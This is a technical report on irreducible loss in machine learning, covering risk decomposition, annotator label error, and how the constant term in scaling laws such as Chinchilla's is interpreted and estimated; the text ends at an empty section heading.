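# Estimating the error that no model in a class can remove: irreducible loss, error plateaus and annotator agreement

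## What error is left when no model in a class fits the target?

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to labelled examples, such as messages marked as breaking a rule or not, or passages of text paired with the word that came next. Someone picks a family of models and runs a training procedure that searches the family for a member whose outputs agree with the labels. If no member matches the target exactly, some error remains even when the search finds the best one. For example, a straight line cannot separate the points inside a circle from the points outside it, however many points the training set contains. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more data, a larger model or more careful labelling would like to know how large the remaining error is.

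Statistical learning theory has a standard way to account for this error. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of predictors that a model family can represent, such as all the functions a neural network can compute under different settings of its weights. The risk $R(h)$ of a predictor $h$ is its expected loss on fresh data from a stated distribution, where the loss is a penalty for each prediction. The simplest penalty, 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate.

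Three risks matter here. The noise floor $R^*$, also known as the Bayes risk, is the lowest risk any predictor could have given the same inputs. It can sit above zero because the labels themselves vary. The best-in-class risk $R_H$ is the lowest risk reachable by any predictor in $H$. Then there is $R(\hat h)$, the risk of the model $\hat h$ that training actually produced, which developers estimate from held-out data. Adding and subtracting the first two gives

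$$R(\hat h) = R^* + (R_H - R^*) + (R(\hat h) - R_H),$$

or in words: observed risk = noise floor + approximation gap + training shortfall. No term can be negative, since $H$ is only a part of all possible predictors and $\hat h$ is only one member of $H$. The identity is pure arithmetic and holds for any class and any data. The trouble is that held-out data give a direct estimate of the left-hand side only.

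*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, separates the training shortfall into estimation error and optimization error. Estimation error arises because the learner minimizes average loss on a finite sample instead of the true risk, and optimization error arises because the optimizer stops before it reaches that minimum. More data reduces estimation error, and longer optimization reduces optimization error. Neither affects the approximation gap, which changes only when the class changes, and a larger class tends to have a larger estimation error.

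Some textbooks use "approximation error" for all of $R_H$, including the noise floor. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses it only for the difference $R_H - R^*$, which this report calls the approximation gap. The realizability gap is the sum of the noise floor and the approximation gap, which is all the error that remains with the best hypothesis in the class.

### Realizable and non-realizable targets

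A target is realizable when some hypothesis in the class has zero risk. The noise floor and the approximation gap are then both zero, and all of the trained model's error is training shortfall. A target can be unrealizable because identical inputs receive different labels or because the labels follow a fixed rule that no member of the class can express, and often both reasons apply.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simple example of a target that no model in a class can fit. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", have "her mind" and "his mind" as their only correct endings. Both prompts end in the same two words, so a trigram model must treat them identically. If it answers "her mind" with probability $q$ and "his mind" otherwise, it errs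 on the first prompt with probability $1-q$ and on the second with probability $q$, which averages to one half whatever $q$ is. The labels are not noisy, so the noise floor is zero and the whole 50% error is approximation gap.

That 50% does not measure the quality of the learning algorithm, because an algorithm that searched the trigram class perfectly would have the same error as one that picked a trigram model at random. Both would fail a standard of zero error. Learning theory therefore uses a relative standard when it drops the assumption of realizability, which is called agnostic learning. With high probability, the algorithm must return a hypothesis with $R(\hat h) \le R_H + \varepsilon$ for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. This guarantee bounds the training shortfall but not $R_H$ itself, which could be 1% or 40% depending on the task and the choice of class.

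Dropping the assumption also makes the guarantee dearer. For a class of a million hypotheses, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the standard bound asks for about 1,700 examples if the target is realizable and about 350,000 if it may not be, because the required sample grows with $1/\varepsilon$ in the first case and $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the second. (These are sample sizes that suffice. A particular problem may need far fewer.)

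The same shift appears in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. Learners there are usually judged by regret, which is the number of mistakes they make minus the number made by the best hypothesis in hindsight. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) applies a general conversion that turns a learner making at most $M$ mistakes on any realizable sequence into a randomized learner whose regret over $T$ rounds on an arbitrary sequence is of order $\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $M = 100$ and a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 mistakes beyond the best hypothesis, or 1% of rounds. The bound does not limit how many mistakes the best hypothesis itself makes.

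### The terms under 0-1 loss and log loss

For binary labels under 0-1 loss, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a new label for input $x$ is "violation". The best prediction is the more probable label, which is wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$. The noise floor is the average of this probability over inputs. An item that splits annotators 70 to 30 contributes 0.3, an evenly split item contributes 0.5, and a unanimous item contributes 0. Choosing the less probable label adds $|2\eta(x)-1|$ to the expected loss on an item. This is 0.4 for the 70–30 item, 1 for a unanimous item, and 0 for an even split, where both labels are equally good predictions.

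This item-by-item calculation works for the noise floor because an unrestricted predictor can choose its output for each input separately. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* notes that averaging the best result the class can achieve on each input gives only a lower bound on the best-in-class risk $R_H$, since a single hypothesis has to serve all inputs. The bound can be loose. In the trigram example, one model completes the "she" prompt perfectly and another completes the "he" prompt perfectly, so the item-by-item average is zero, but $R_H$ is one half.

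Language models output probabilities, and their usual training objective is log loss: the penalty is $-\ln q(y \mid x)$, where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. A probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. If the labels for input $x$ really follow the distribution $p$, the expected loss on that input is

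$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln q(y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels for that input, which measures how unpredictable they are. Its average over inputs is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the noise floor under log loss. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It is not symmetric, so the order of $p$ and $q$ matters.

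On the 70–30 item, a model that gives the two labels 90% and 10% has an expected log loss of 0.76 nats. The entropy is 0.61 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.15. Under 0-1 loss, the same model has no excess error because it favours the 70% label. The size of each term, and whether it is zero, therefore depends on the loss.

The average KL divergence between the true label distribution and the trained model is the sum of the approximation gap and the training shortfall. The approximation gap is the smallest average divergence any model in the class achieves, and the shortfall is the trained model's additional divergence. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) write the noise floor, approximation gap and training shortfall in exactly this form for next-word prediction. Their class is the set of all transformers (the standard language-model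 architecture) with $N$ parameters, and they call the noise floor the "entropy of natural text". Their shortfall term combines the effects of limited data and unfinished optimization, because the models see each example only once.

Log loss is one case of a more general decomposition. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) states that risk equals a divergence plus a generalized entropy for any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only for the true answer. With squared error, the entropy is the variance of the outcome, and the divergence is the squared distance between the predicted and true means.

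The noise floor depends on both the world and the choice of inputs. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes this dependence explicit for text by defining a separate Bayes risk for each length of visible context. The same applies to the trigram case. If only the last two words count as the input, the two endings are equally likely given that input, so the 50% error counts as noise floor rather than approximation gap, and the total error is unchanged.

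Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the uncertainty that remains once the input is known into two parts. The resolvable part comes from missing information that someone could supply, for example by retrieving a document or clarifying a specification. The subjective part arises because the right output depends on a reader's taste or on judgments nobody could specify. In Majumdar's scheme, only the subjective part is permanent. Deciding which part an ambiguity belongs to will often be a judgment call.

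### A moderation example, and an error outside the sum

Suppose a platform wants a classifier that marks whether messages violate its written policy. Of every 1,000 messages, annotators split evenly on 100 and agree unanimously on the other 900. The test label for each message is one randomly chosen annotator's verdict. The best hypothesis in the class gets 20 of the unanimous messages wrong, and the trained model gets 40 of them wrong.

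| Messages | Expected errors, best possible predictor | Expected errors, best in class | Expected errors, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 evenly split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 unanimous | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Risk over all 1,000 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The noise floor is 5%, the approximation gap is 2% and the training shortfall is 2%, which add up to the observed 9%. Perfect training within this class would reduce the error to 7%. Getting below 7% requires a different class, and getting below 5% requires different inputs or labels.

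Suppose that on 30 of the 900 unanimous messages, or 3% of all messages, every annotator gave the wrong verdict under the written policy, perhaps because they all overlooked the same exception. The numbers in the table would stay the same. The labels on those 30 messages do not vary, so they add nothing to the noise floor, and a model that copies the shared mistake is scored as correct. This happens because risk is defined against the labels collected to stand for the policy, and not against the policy itself, which is the developer's intended target (the behaviour the developer actually wants).

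The observed 9% error only loosely limits the error against the policy. On the 900 unanimous messages, the trained model departs from the labels 40 times. If none of those departures falls on a mislabelled message, the model breaks with the policy 70 times, with 40 errors of its own and 30 inherited from the labels. If 30 of them do, it breaks with the policy only 10 times. The evenly split messages add to the uncertainty, since an even split does not show which label the policy favours. A predictor that applied the policy correctly to all 900 messages would also have a higher measured error (8%) than one that reproduced the annotators' mistake (5%).

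Content moderation has this structure. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms generally write policies for frontline reviewers as strict rules that leave little to discretion, and train models to predict what the reviewers would decide. Reviewers can misapply these rules. In a human audit for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), an image moderation benchmark, people judging images against a supplied policy did worse than the quality of the benchmark's labels would suggest, because small clauses could change the correct answer.

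The wording of the annotators' question can also change the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, covering clothing, school meals, pets and forum comments, and had 2,000 items per code labeled in two ways, with 20 people labeling each item each way. One group reported whether certain features were present, and the researchers counted any listed feature as a violation. The other group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The share of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and models trained on the feature reports found more violations than people did when judging the rule. Each set of labels has its own noise floor, and the identity holds for both, so it can't be used to decide which set represents the intended target.

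*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models an annotator's label as the item's true value plus three errors, one tied to the item, one to the annotator and one to the occasion. Subtracting one annotator's label from another's on the same item cancels both the true value and the item-level error. Disagreement therefore reflects only the other two errors and can't reveal mistakes that the annotators share.

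A stronger model does not necessarily help either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten common benchmarks and found that higher-capacity models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, and did worse on the mislabelled items once the labels were corrected. The corrections did not change the models' overall rankings.

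Practitioners try to estimate the terms of the identity from three signals. The first is the constant in a scaling-law fit, which is the loss predicted for unlimited model size and data. They usually treat it as the noise floor, and both *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) interpret it as the entropy of the data. The second is a plateau in held-out error, which they tend to treat as the best-in-class risk or, as Majumdar does for saturated benchmarks, as a limit set by the task itself. The third is disagreement between annotators, which they treat as label noise and therefore also as the noise floor, a habit Chew and colleagues describe as common in machine learning research.

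## What does the constant term in a scaling law stand for?

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the final losses of many training runs of different sizes, mostly to predict the loss of a run that would be too expensive to try. The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and goes by the name of Chinchilla, the language model that DeepMind trained to test it:

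$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and $L$ is the predicted loss in nats per token. The other five symbols are fitted constants. Both fractions shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so the irreducible term $E$ is the predicted loss of a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data.

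The three terms are usually interpreted as the noise floor, the approximation gap and the training shortfall, in that order. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents $E$ as the entropy of natural text.

### Chinchilla's loss, term by term

The fit used more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. It gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so limited capacity costs 406.4/4,870, or 0.083 nats. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so limited data costs 410.7/2,520, or 0.163 nats. The predicted loss is

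$$1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936.$$

More data can remove only the last of these terms. The best-in-class loss for 70-billion-parameter transformers is therefore $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, about 1.77 nats. By the formula, extra data can lower this model's loss by up to 0.16 nats, but treating $E$ as the limit would put that figure at 0.25. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens, and halving the capacity term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters.

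By the same arithmetic, a larger model can have a higher predicted loss than a smaller one. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its capacity term is 0.052 and its data term is 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.993. The best-in-class loss is lower for Gopher's class than for the smaller model's (1.74 against 1.77), but Gopher's training left it further above that loss.

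These figures assume that the fitted value of $E$ is correct, but none of the runs used in the fit had a loss close to it. At the study's largest fixed compute budget, $3 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, the lowest loss the formula allows is about 2.23 nats, more than half a nat above $E$. Researchers who later refitted the same runs got different constants.

### How the constant came to be called entropy

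The interpretation of the constant as the entropy of the data goes back to Henighan and colleagues, who in 2020 trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In each domain, they fitted the loss with a constant plus a single power law in either model size or compute. They interpreted the power-law term as the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's. They noted that this interpretation assumes an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the data distribution exactly.

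For 8×8-pixel images, extrapolating over dataset size gave a limit of 599 nats per image, and extrapolating over compute gave 602. For 16×16 images, the two limits were 2,013 and 2,023. Agreement within about half a percent is good evidence that this family of models has one limit. It is weaker evidence that the limit is the entropy of the images, because the same kind of transformer produced both estimates, and anything that transformers could never learn about the images would raise both estimates.

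Their fits for language had no constant term, and they wrote that even the largest models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave an estimate two years later, with the more careful wording that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

The derivation behind that sentence starts from the exact three-term decomposition and assumes a functional form for each term. Theory suggests that the capacity term falls as $1/N^{1/2}$ for two-layer networks, and that the optimization term falls no faster than $1/D^{1/2}$. For transformers, these forms are guesses, with parameters then fitted to data. The formula has no separate term for an approximation gap that levels off above zero.

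Suppose that it does level off. Let the gap at size $N$ be $a + A/N^{\alpha}$, where $a$ is the part that no increase in size removes, and let the training shortfall be $b + B/D^{\beta}$, where $b$ is the part that no increase in data removes. Adding the noise floor $R^*$ gives

$$L(N,D) = (R^* + a + b) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

This has exactly the Chinchilla form, with $E = R^* + a + b$. The training runs identify only the sum, so even a perfect fit would not show how much of $E$ is noise floor. Calling $E$ the entropy of text assumes that $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

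Several theories derive scaling laws in which the constant is a conditional entropy, though they don't necessarily confirm that interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) starts from an omniscient predictor that knows the process generating the data. Even this predictor has an expected loss equal to the conditional entropy of the next outcome, and in the theory, more data and a larger model can reduce any loss above that. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) considers each position in the context separately. If training succeeds, the KL divergence at every position goes to zero, and the average loss falls to the entropy rate of the text within the context window.

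Majumdar arrives at a different formula, in which the loss above the conditional entropy depends on whichever is scarcer, data or capacity. The Chinchilla sum is a special case that holds when the two are in balance. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which models learning as the gradual coverage of rarer and rarer patterns, starts by defining $E$ as the Bayes error.

These theories explain how fast a learner approaches the noise floor, assuming it gets there. We need experiments to find out whether a particular architecture and optimizer would get there.

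### Constants where the answers have no noise

One way to test the entropy reading is to look at tasks whose noise floor is known to be zero, such as the mathematics problems in the 2020 study. A program generated the problems, each had one correct answer, and only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. Henighan and colleagues remark that the entropy should be zero here. Yet on a test set of problems harder than those in training, the fit over model size gave a constant of 0.28 nats per token and the fit over compute gave 0.14.

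Part of the explanation is that the test problems came from a different distribution than the training data. Even if a model learned its training distribution perfectly, its test loss would include the KL divergence from the test distribution to the training one. More training data of the same kind does not reduce that divergence, so it is part of the constant. The factor of two between the two fits needs some other explanation. The largest models had not fully converged, and the researchers suspected that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had distorted the compute trend.

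Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a language model's internal activations into features, give a cleaner case. An autoencoder of width $n$ has $n$ features and reconstructs each input using at most $k$ of them. The target is the input itself, so there is no label noise, and an unrestricted predictor could copy it. Increasing the width alone could also in principle remove the error, because infinitely many features packed densely through the space of activations would allow perfect reconstruction even with $k = 1$.

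Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that adding a constant term substantially improved their scaling fits, though they wrote that the reason for it was not clear to them at first. They hypothesize that the activations contain some unstructured noise alongside the features. As the autoencoder grows, structured parts of the activations become easier to represent, but the error on unstructured noise would fall with an exponent close to zero.

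A rough calculation shows why such a term would look constant. When $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional space, the squared distance from a random location to the nearest point shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/d}$. When $d = 1{,}000$, multiplying the number of points by a million reduces this squared distance by less than 3%. Nobody could distinguish it from a true constant over any range of sizes that are practical to train, even though it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

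The fitted constant also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In the joint fit for GPT-4's activations, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the constant from about 20% to about 18% of the error of always guessing the mean, even though the activations are the same. The "noise" in this hypothesis also differs from label noise because it is in the input, where the autoencoder could in principle read it.

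Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds an example in which the training procedure matters more than the model's capacity. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 held-out ones. Pass rates cannot exceed 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve in compute $C$ instead of a power law (the notation here differs slightly from theirs):

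$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b'}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_\infty$ is the pass rate with unlimited compute, so $1 - R_\infty$ corresponds to $E$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $R_\infty$, and $b'$ sets the steepness of the curve.

Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised $R_\infty$ from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generated answers and the software that computed updates had been assigning slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the training method depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Replacing the loss function also raised $R_\infty$. Changing the order of the problems or how rewards were normalized mostly affected how fast the model reached its limit.

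The problems and the network stayed the same, so label noise cannot explain those nine percentage points, and the network's capacity is unlikely to. They belong to $b$, the part of the training shortfall that more of the same training would not remove. The fitted limits have some support over one doubling of compute, since a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

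### One dataset, several limits

If the constant were a property of the data, changing the training recipe would not change it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried several recipes on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no restriction on compute. With standard practice, repeating the data too often or enlarging the model too far led to overfitting, and held-out loss rose. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual setting, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, and they could fit a limit. They then averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, and finally let both the number and the size of those models grow.

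| Recipe, on the same 200 million tokens | What grows without limit | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (best run found) | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of models | 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning |
| Ensemble of larger and larger models | Number and size of models | 3.17 |

Because the data is fixed, each limit includes the loss added by having only 200 million tokens, so it corresponds to $E + B/D^{\beta}$ in the Chinchilla formula, not to $E$ alone. The formula gives one value of that sum for each amount of data, but the limits of the recipes here differ by up to 0.26 nats.

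Kim and colleagues also showed this without comparing two extrapolations. They generated text from an ensemble of eight models, mixed it with the original tokens and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, below the 3.43 that the fit gave as the limit for models of any size trained on the same data with strong weight decay. The 3.43 was therefore a limit for one training recipe, and a better recipe could reach a lower loss with the same data. Similarly, Chinchilla's 1.77 is the best-in-class loss at 70 billion parameters only if the Chinchilla recipe, given unlimited data, would find the best transformer of that size. Otherwise, the true best-in-class loss is lower.

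The constant can also change with the training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) fits the Chinchilla form to about 700 runs on different mixtures of web text and machine-written text. $E$ was lowest for a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones, and highest for ordinary web text alone. The entropy of a fixed test text does not depend on a model's training data, so if the models were all tested on the same text, the differences in $E$ must come from the match between training and test data or from what the models manage to learn.

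Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, state the general rule that a fit is conditional on one architecture family, one training distribution and one training recipe, which includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, regularization, batch size and method of choosing settings. All of these reshape the loss surface, and the fitted constants absorb their effects. In their extended formula, a model with a finite supply of distinct examples never reaches $E$, even with unlimited compute, and its best loss gets worse once the model exceeds a certain size.

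*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule by fitting a separate constant for each "scaling ladder", a series of increasingly large models trained in a consistent way. After subtracting the constant and rescaling, the loss curves of different-sized models fall onto a single curve, and using a constant far from the fitted one spoils the match. This checks that the constant suits the ladder, but it can't show whether the constant is entropy or a permanent gap, because subtraction removes both.

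### Do better architectures lower the constant?

*Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) says that most modelling and optimization techniques do little except lower $E$, a claim it credits to a social-media post by Katie Everett. The same section describes $E$ as the entropy of text. These statements conflict, because a new optimizer does not make English more predictable. If it lowers $E$, then part of $E$ was not entropy.

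The evidence for the claim is weaker than its popularity suggests. Some of that evidence comes from earlier studies that fitted a power law with no constant. In such a fit, an improvement that does not change the exponent appears as a parallel shift on a log–log plot. The shift reflects a smaller coefficient $A$ and gives no information about the constant $E$.

The experiment in *Fast and Simplex* has a similar limitation. Roy and colleagues tested a new attention mechanism, left out the constant because they considered it small, and drew straight lines through the logarithms of the losses at three model sizes. They interpreted the steeper line as a better exponent. But when a constant is present, the local steepness of such a line is $\alpha (L - E)/L$. This also increases if the constant $E$ falls while the exponent $\alpha$ stays the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish a better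 exponent from a lower constant.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) takes the opposite approach to comparing architectures, fitting one common $E$ to image-and-text models with and without a separate component for processing images. Both kinds are given the same examples and prediction task, so they must share a noise floor. The paper notes that interpreting $E$ as this floor assumes that the approximation error of both architectures can vanish as they grow. It also warns that separate constants can absorb differences within the range of sizes tested without identifying two distinct limits. This caution applies to every comparison of fitted constants above, most strongly where the extrapolation is long.

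There is a theoretical reason to expect the constant to differ between architectures in some cases. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Olmo Hybrid* that models combining attention with recurrent layers can solve certain formal problems, related to evaluating code, that neither component can express alone. If predicting some text requires solving such problems, a pure transformer has an approximation gap that more parameters do not close, and a more expressive architecture can have a lower irreducible loss. However, when they fitted scaling laws to hybrids and transformers, they found no clear evidence that the constants differed. The hybrid's measured advantage was in efficiency. Its 7-billion-parameter version matched a comparable transformer's loss on web text after training on 35% fewer tokens.

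The estimated constant depends on the choice of formula, even when architecture, data and recipe are fixed. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on program code. The Chinchilla form gives a substantial constant, while Farseer, in which the effect of data depends on model size, gives a limit near zero. The paper suggests that zero may be closer to the truth because nearly every long passage in a finite corpus is unique, and a passage that occurs once has only one continuation.

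That argument applies to the corpus, not to the process that produced it. Risk is the expected loss on fresh data, and a programmer who reached the same point in a file again might well write something else. A model that memorized every continuation in its training set would have zero loss on that set but could still do badly on new code. So the argument gives no reason to think that the noise floor of code is zero, but the sensitivity to the formula remains.

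### When the constant equals the noise floor

Kim and colleagues also repeated their experiments at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a second law, this time in the amount of data. They fitted it to the best losses they found for the standard recipe, and to the fitted limits for the other two recipes, strong weight decay and ensembles of growing models. The second law gave the three recipes limits between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, whereas they had been 0.58 nats apart at 200 million tokens.

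They explain that the limits should coincide because any two procedures that reach the Bayes-optimal error with infinite data and compute must end at the same loss, the entropy of text. The result is consistent with this and is probably the best support for the entropy reading among these experiments. But each limit is fitted to four points, which for two of the recipes are themselves extrapolations, and the researchers expect the fits to be noisy. All three recipes also use the same style of transformer, the same 4,096-token context and the same source of text. Anything that architecture cannot learn would raise all three limits by the same amount, so they would agree just as closely if $a$ were 0.1 nats as if it were zero.

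$E$ is therefore best understood as the loss that one training recipe (a given combination of architecture, data mix, optimizer and settings) would approach with scale if the fitted formula continued to hold. The recipe's true limit equals the noise floor only if its predictions converge to the true distribution of the test data. Otherwise the limit is higher, because $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative. The fitted value could still fall above or below the noise floor, because extrapolation adds its own error.

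*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an $E$ of 0.593 bits per byte of text in one of its calculations, extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models. It then repeats the calculation with 0.638, the lowest loss that any of its reference models achieved on the same text (the model was Kimi-K2-Base). Apart from sampling error in the test set, an achieved loss is an upper bound on the noise floor, and it requires no assumption about what happens at infinite scale. The extrapolated value is 7% lower, and the difference depends entirely on the curve used to extrapolate.

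## How precisely can a scaling law's constant be measured?

Nobody can train a model of unlimited size on unlimited data, so researchers have to extrapolate $E$ from how the losses level off. If each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the previous one did, they can add up all the drops still to come and subtract the total from the last loss they measured. A small error in how fast the drops shrink affects every predicted drop, and therefore the estimate of $E$.

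### Three losses and one constant

The arithmetic is easiest with one scale variable and three runs. Suppose the model sizes are $N$, $rN$ and $r^2N$, and the losses follow $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ exactly. Let $a$ be the excess over $E$ at the smallest size, and let $q = r^{-\alpha}$ be the fraction of the excess that remains after each step. Then

$$L_1 - E = a, \qquad L_2 - E = aq, \qquad L_3 - E = aq^2.$$

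The first excess times the last equals the square of the middle one, so $(L_1 - E)(L_3 - E) = (L_2 - E)^2$. Expanding both sides cancels $E^2$ and leaves

$$E = \frac{L_1L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}.$$

Losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20 give $E = 0.35/0.20 = 1.75$. The numerator and denominator are both small differences between much larger numbers, so small errors in the losses matter a lot. Here is what happens if the last loss is off by 0.02, which is less than 1%:

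| Last loss | $E$ | Exponent $\alpha$, if sizes are tenfold apart | Predicted loss of a fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 1.98 |
| 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 2.02 |
| 2.22 | 1.86 | 0.25 | 2.06 |

The fitted constant and exponent rise and fall together, because a low floor approached slowly and a higher floor approached quickly give similar losses over the sizes tested. They also give similar forecasts for the next run. The three values of $E$ span 0.25, while the predicted losses of a fourth run, ten times larger again, span only 0.09. A law can therefore be useful for planning even when its constant is poorly known.

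A small error in the last loss changes the estimate of $E$ by $1/(1-q)^2$ times as much, which is 6.25 times in this example. Spacing the model sizes further apart lowers this multiplier. With Chinchilla's capacity exponent of 0.34, it is about 23 when each model is twice the size of the previous one and about 3.4 when each is ten times the size.

In the worst case, the loss falls by the same amount at each step, for example from 3.00 to 2.75 to 2.50, so the denominator is zero. These losses show no levelling off, and no finite $E$ fits them.

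Real fits use dozens or hundreds of runs, which averages out much of the random error. But they also estimate five constants instead of three, and the trade-off remains.

### The Chinchilla refit

Chinchilla's 1.69, the best-known constant of this kind, was off by more than its published precision suggested. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 original training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01 nats, from the dot's colour. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all large models trained on very little data for their size, and fitted Chinchilla's formula to the other 240.

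Their estimate was $E = 1.817$, with a standard error of 0.03. The original value, to more digits than the paper printed, was 1.693. The shift of 0.12 nats is about one and a half times the whole capacity term of the 70-billion-parameter model. Putting that model's size and data into each set of constants shows where the difference went:

| Constants | $E$ | Capacity term | Data term | Predicted loss |
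|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

(The parts of the last row add up to 1.973 because of rounding.)

The predicted loss is only 0.05 nats higher under the refit than under the unrounded original, and the capacity term barely changes. Most of the increase in $E$ is offset by a drop of nearly half in the data term. A developer using the original constants to decide whether to buy more data would have expected to gain up to 0.14 nats, but under the refit more data could remove at most 0.08.

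Part of the problem was rounding. Printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run, because the formula raises a number in the hundreds of billions to that power. The larger problem for $E$ was that the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum, because the original researchers had averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes every change in the error hundreds of times smaller. The researchers confirmed this after the first version of the refit came out.

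The same bug also made the published intervals so narrow. The researchers estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to random resamples of their runs, but the optimizer hardly moved from its starting point each time. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how compute is divided between parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

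*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) presents a second reconstruction, which recovered 115 points and gave an interval for the same exponent more than forty times as wide as the published one. The paper also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the full-dataset solution. This shortcut is common, and it is worth checking that the optimizer moves from that starting point.

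The refit is better supported than the original, but I would not read its standard error of 0.03 as the full uncertainty in $E$.

Putting the five outliers back raises the estimate to 1.89, so 2% of the runs can move it by more than two standard errors. The standard error is also valid only if the formula is right.

### Many constants, similar fits

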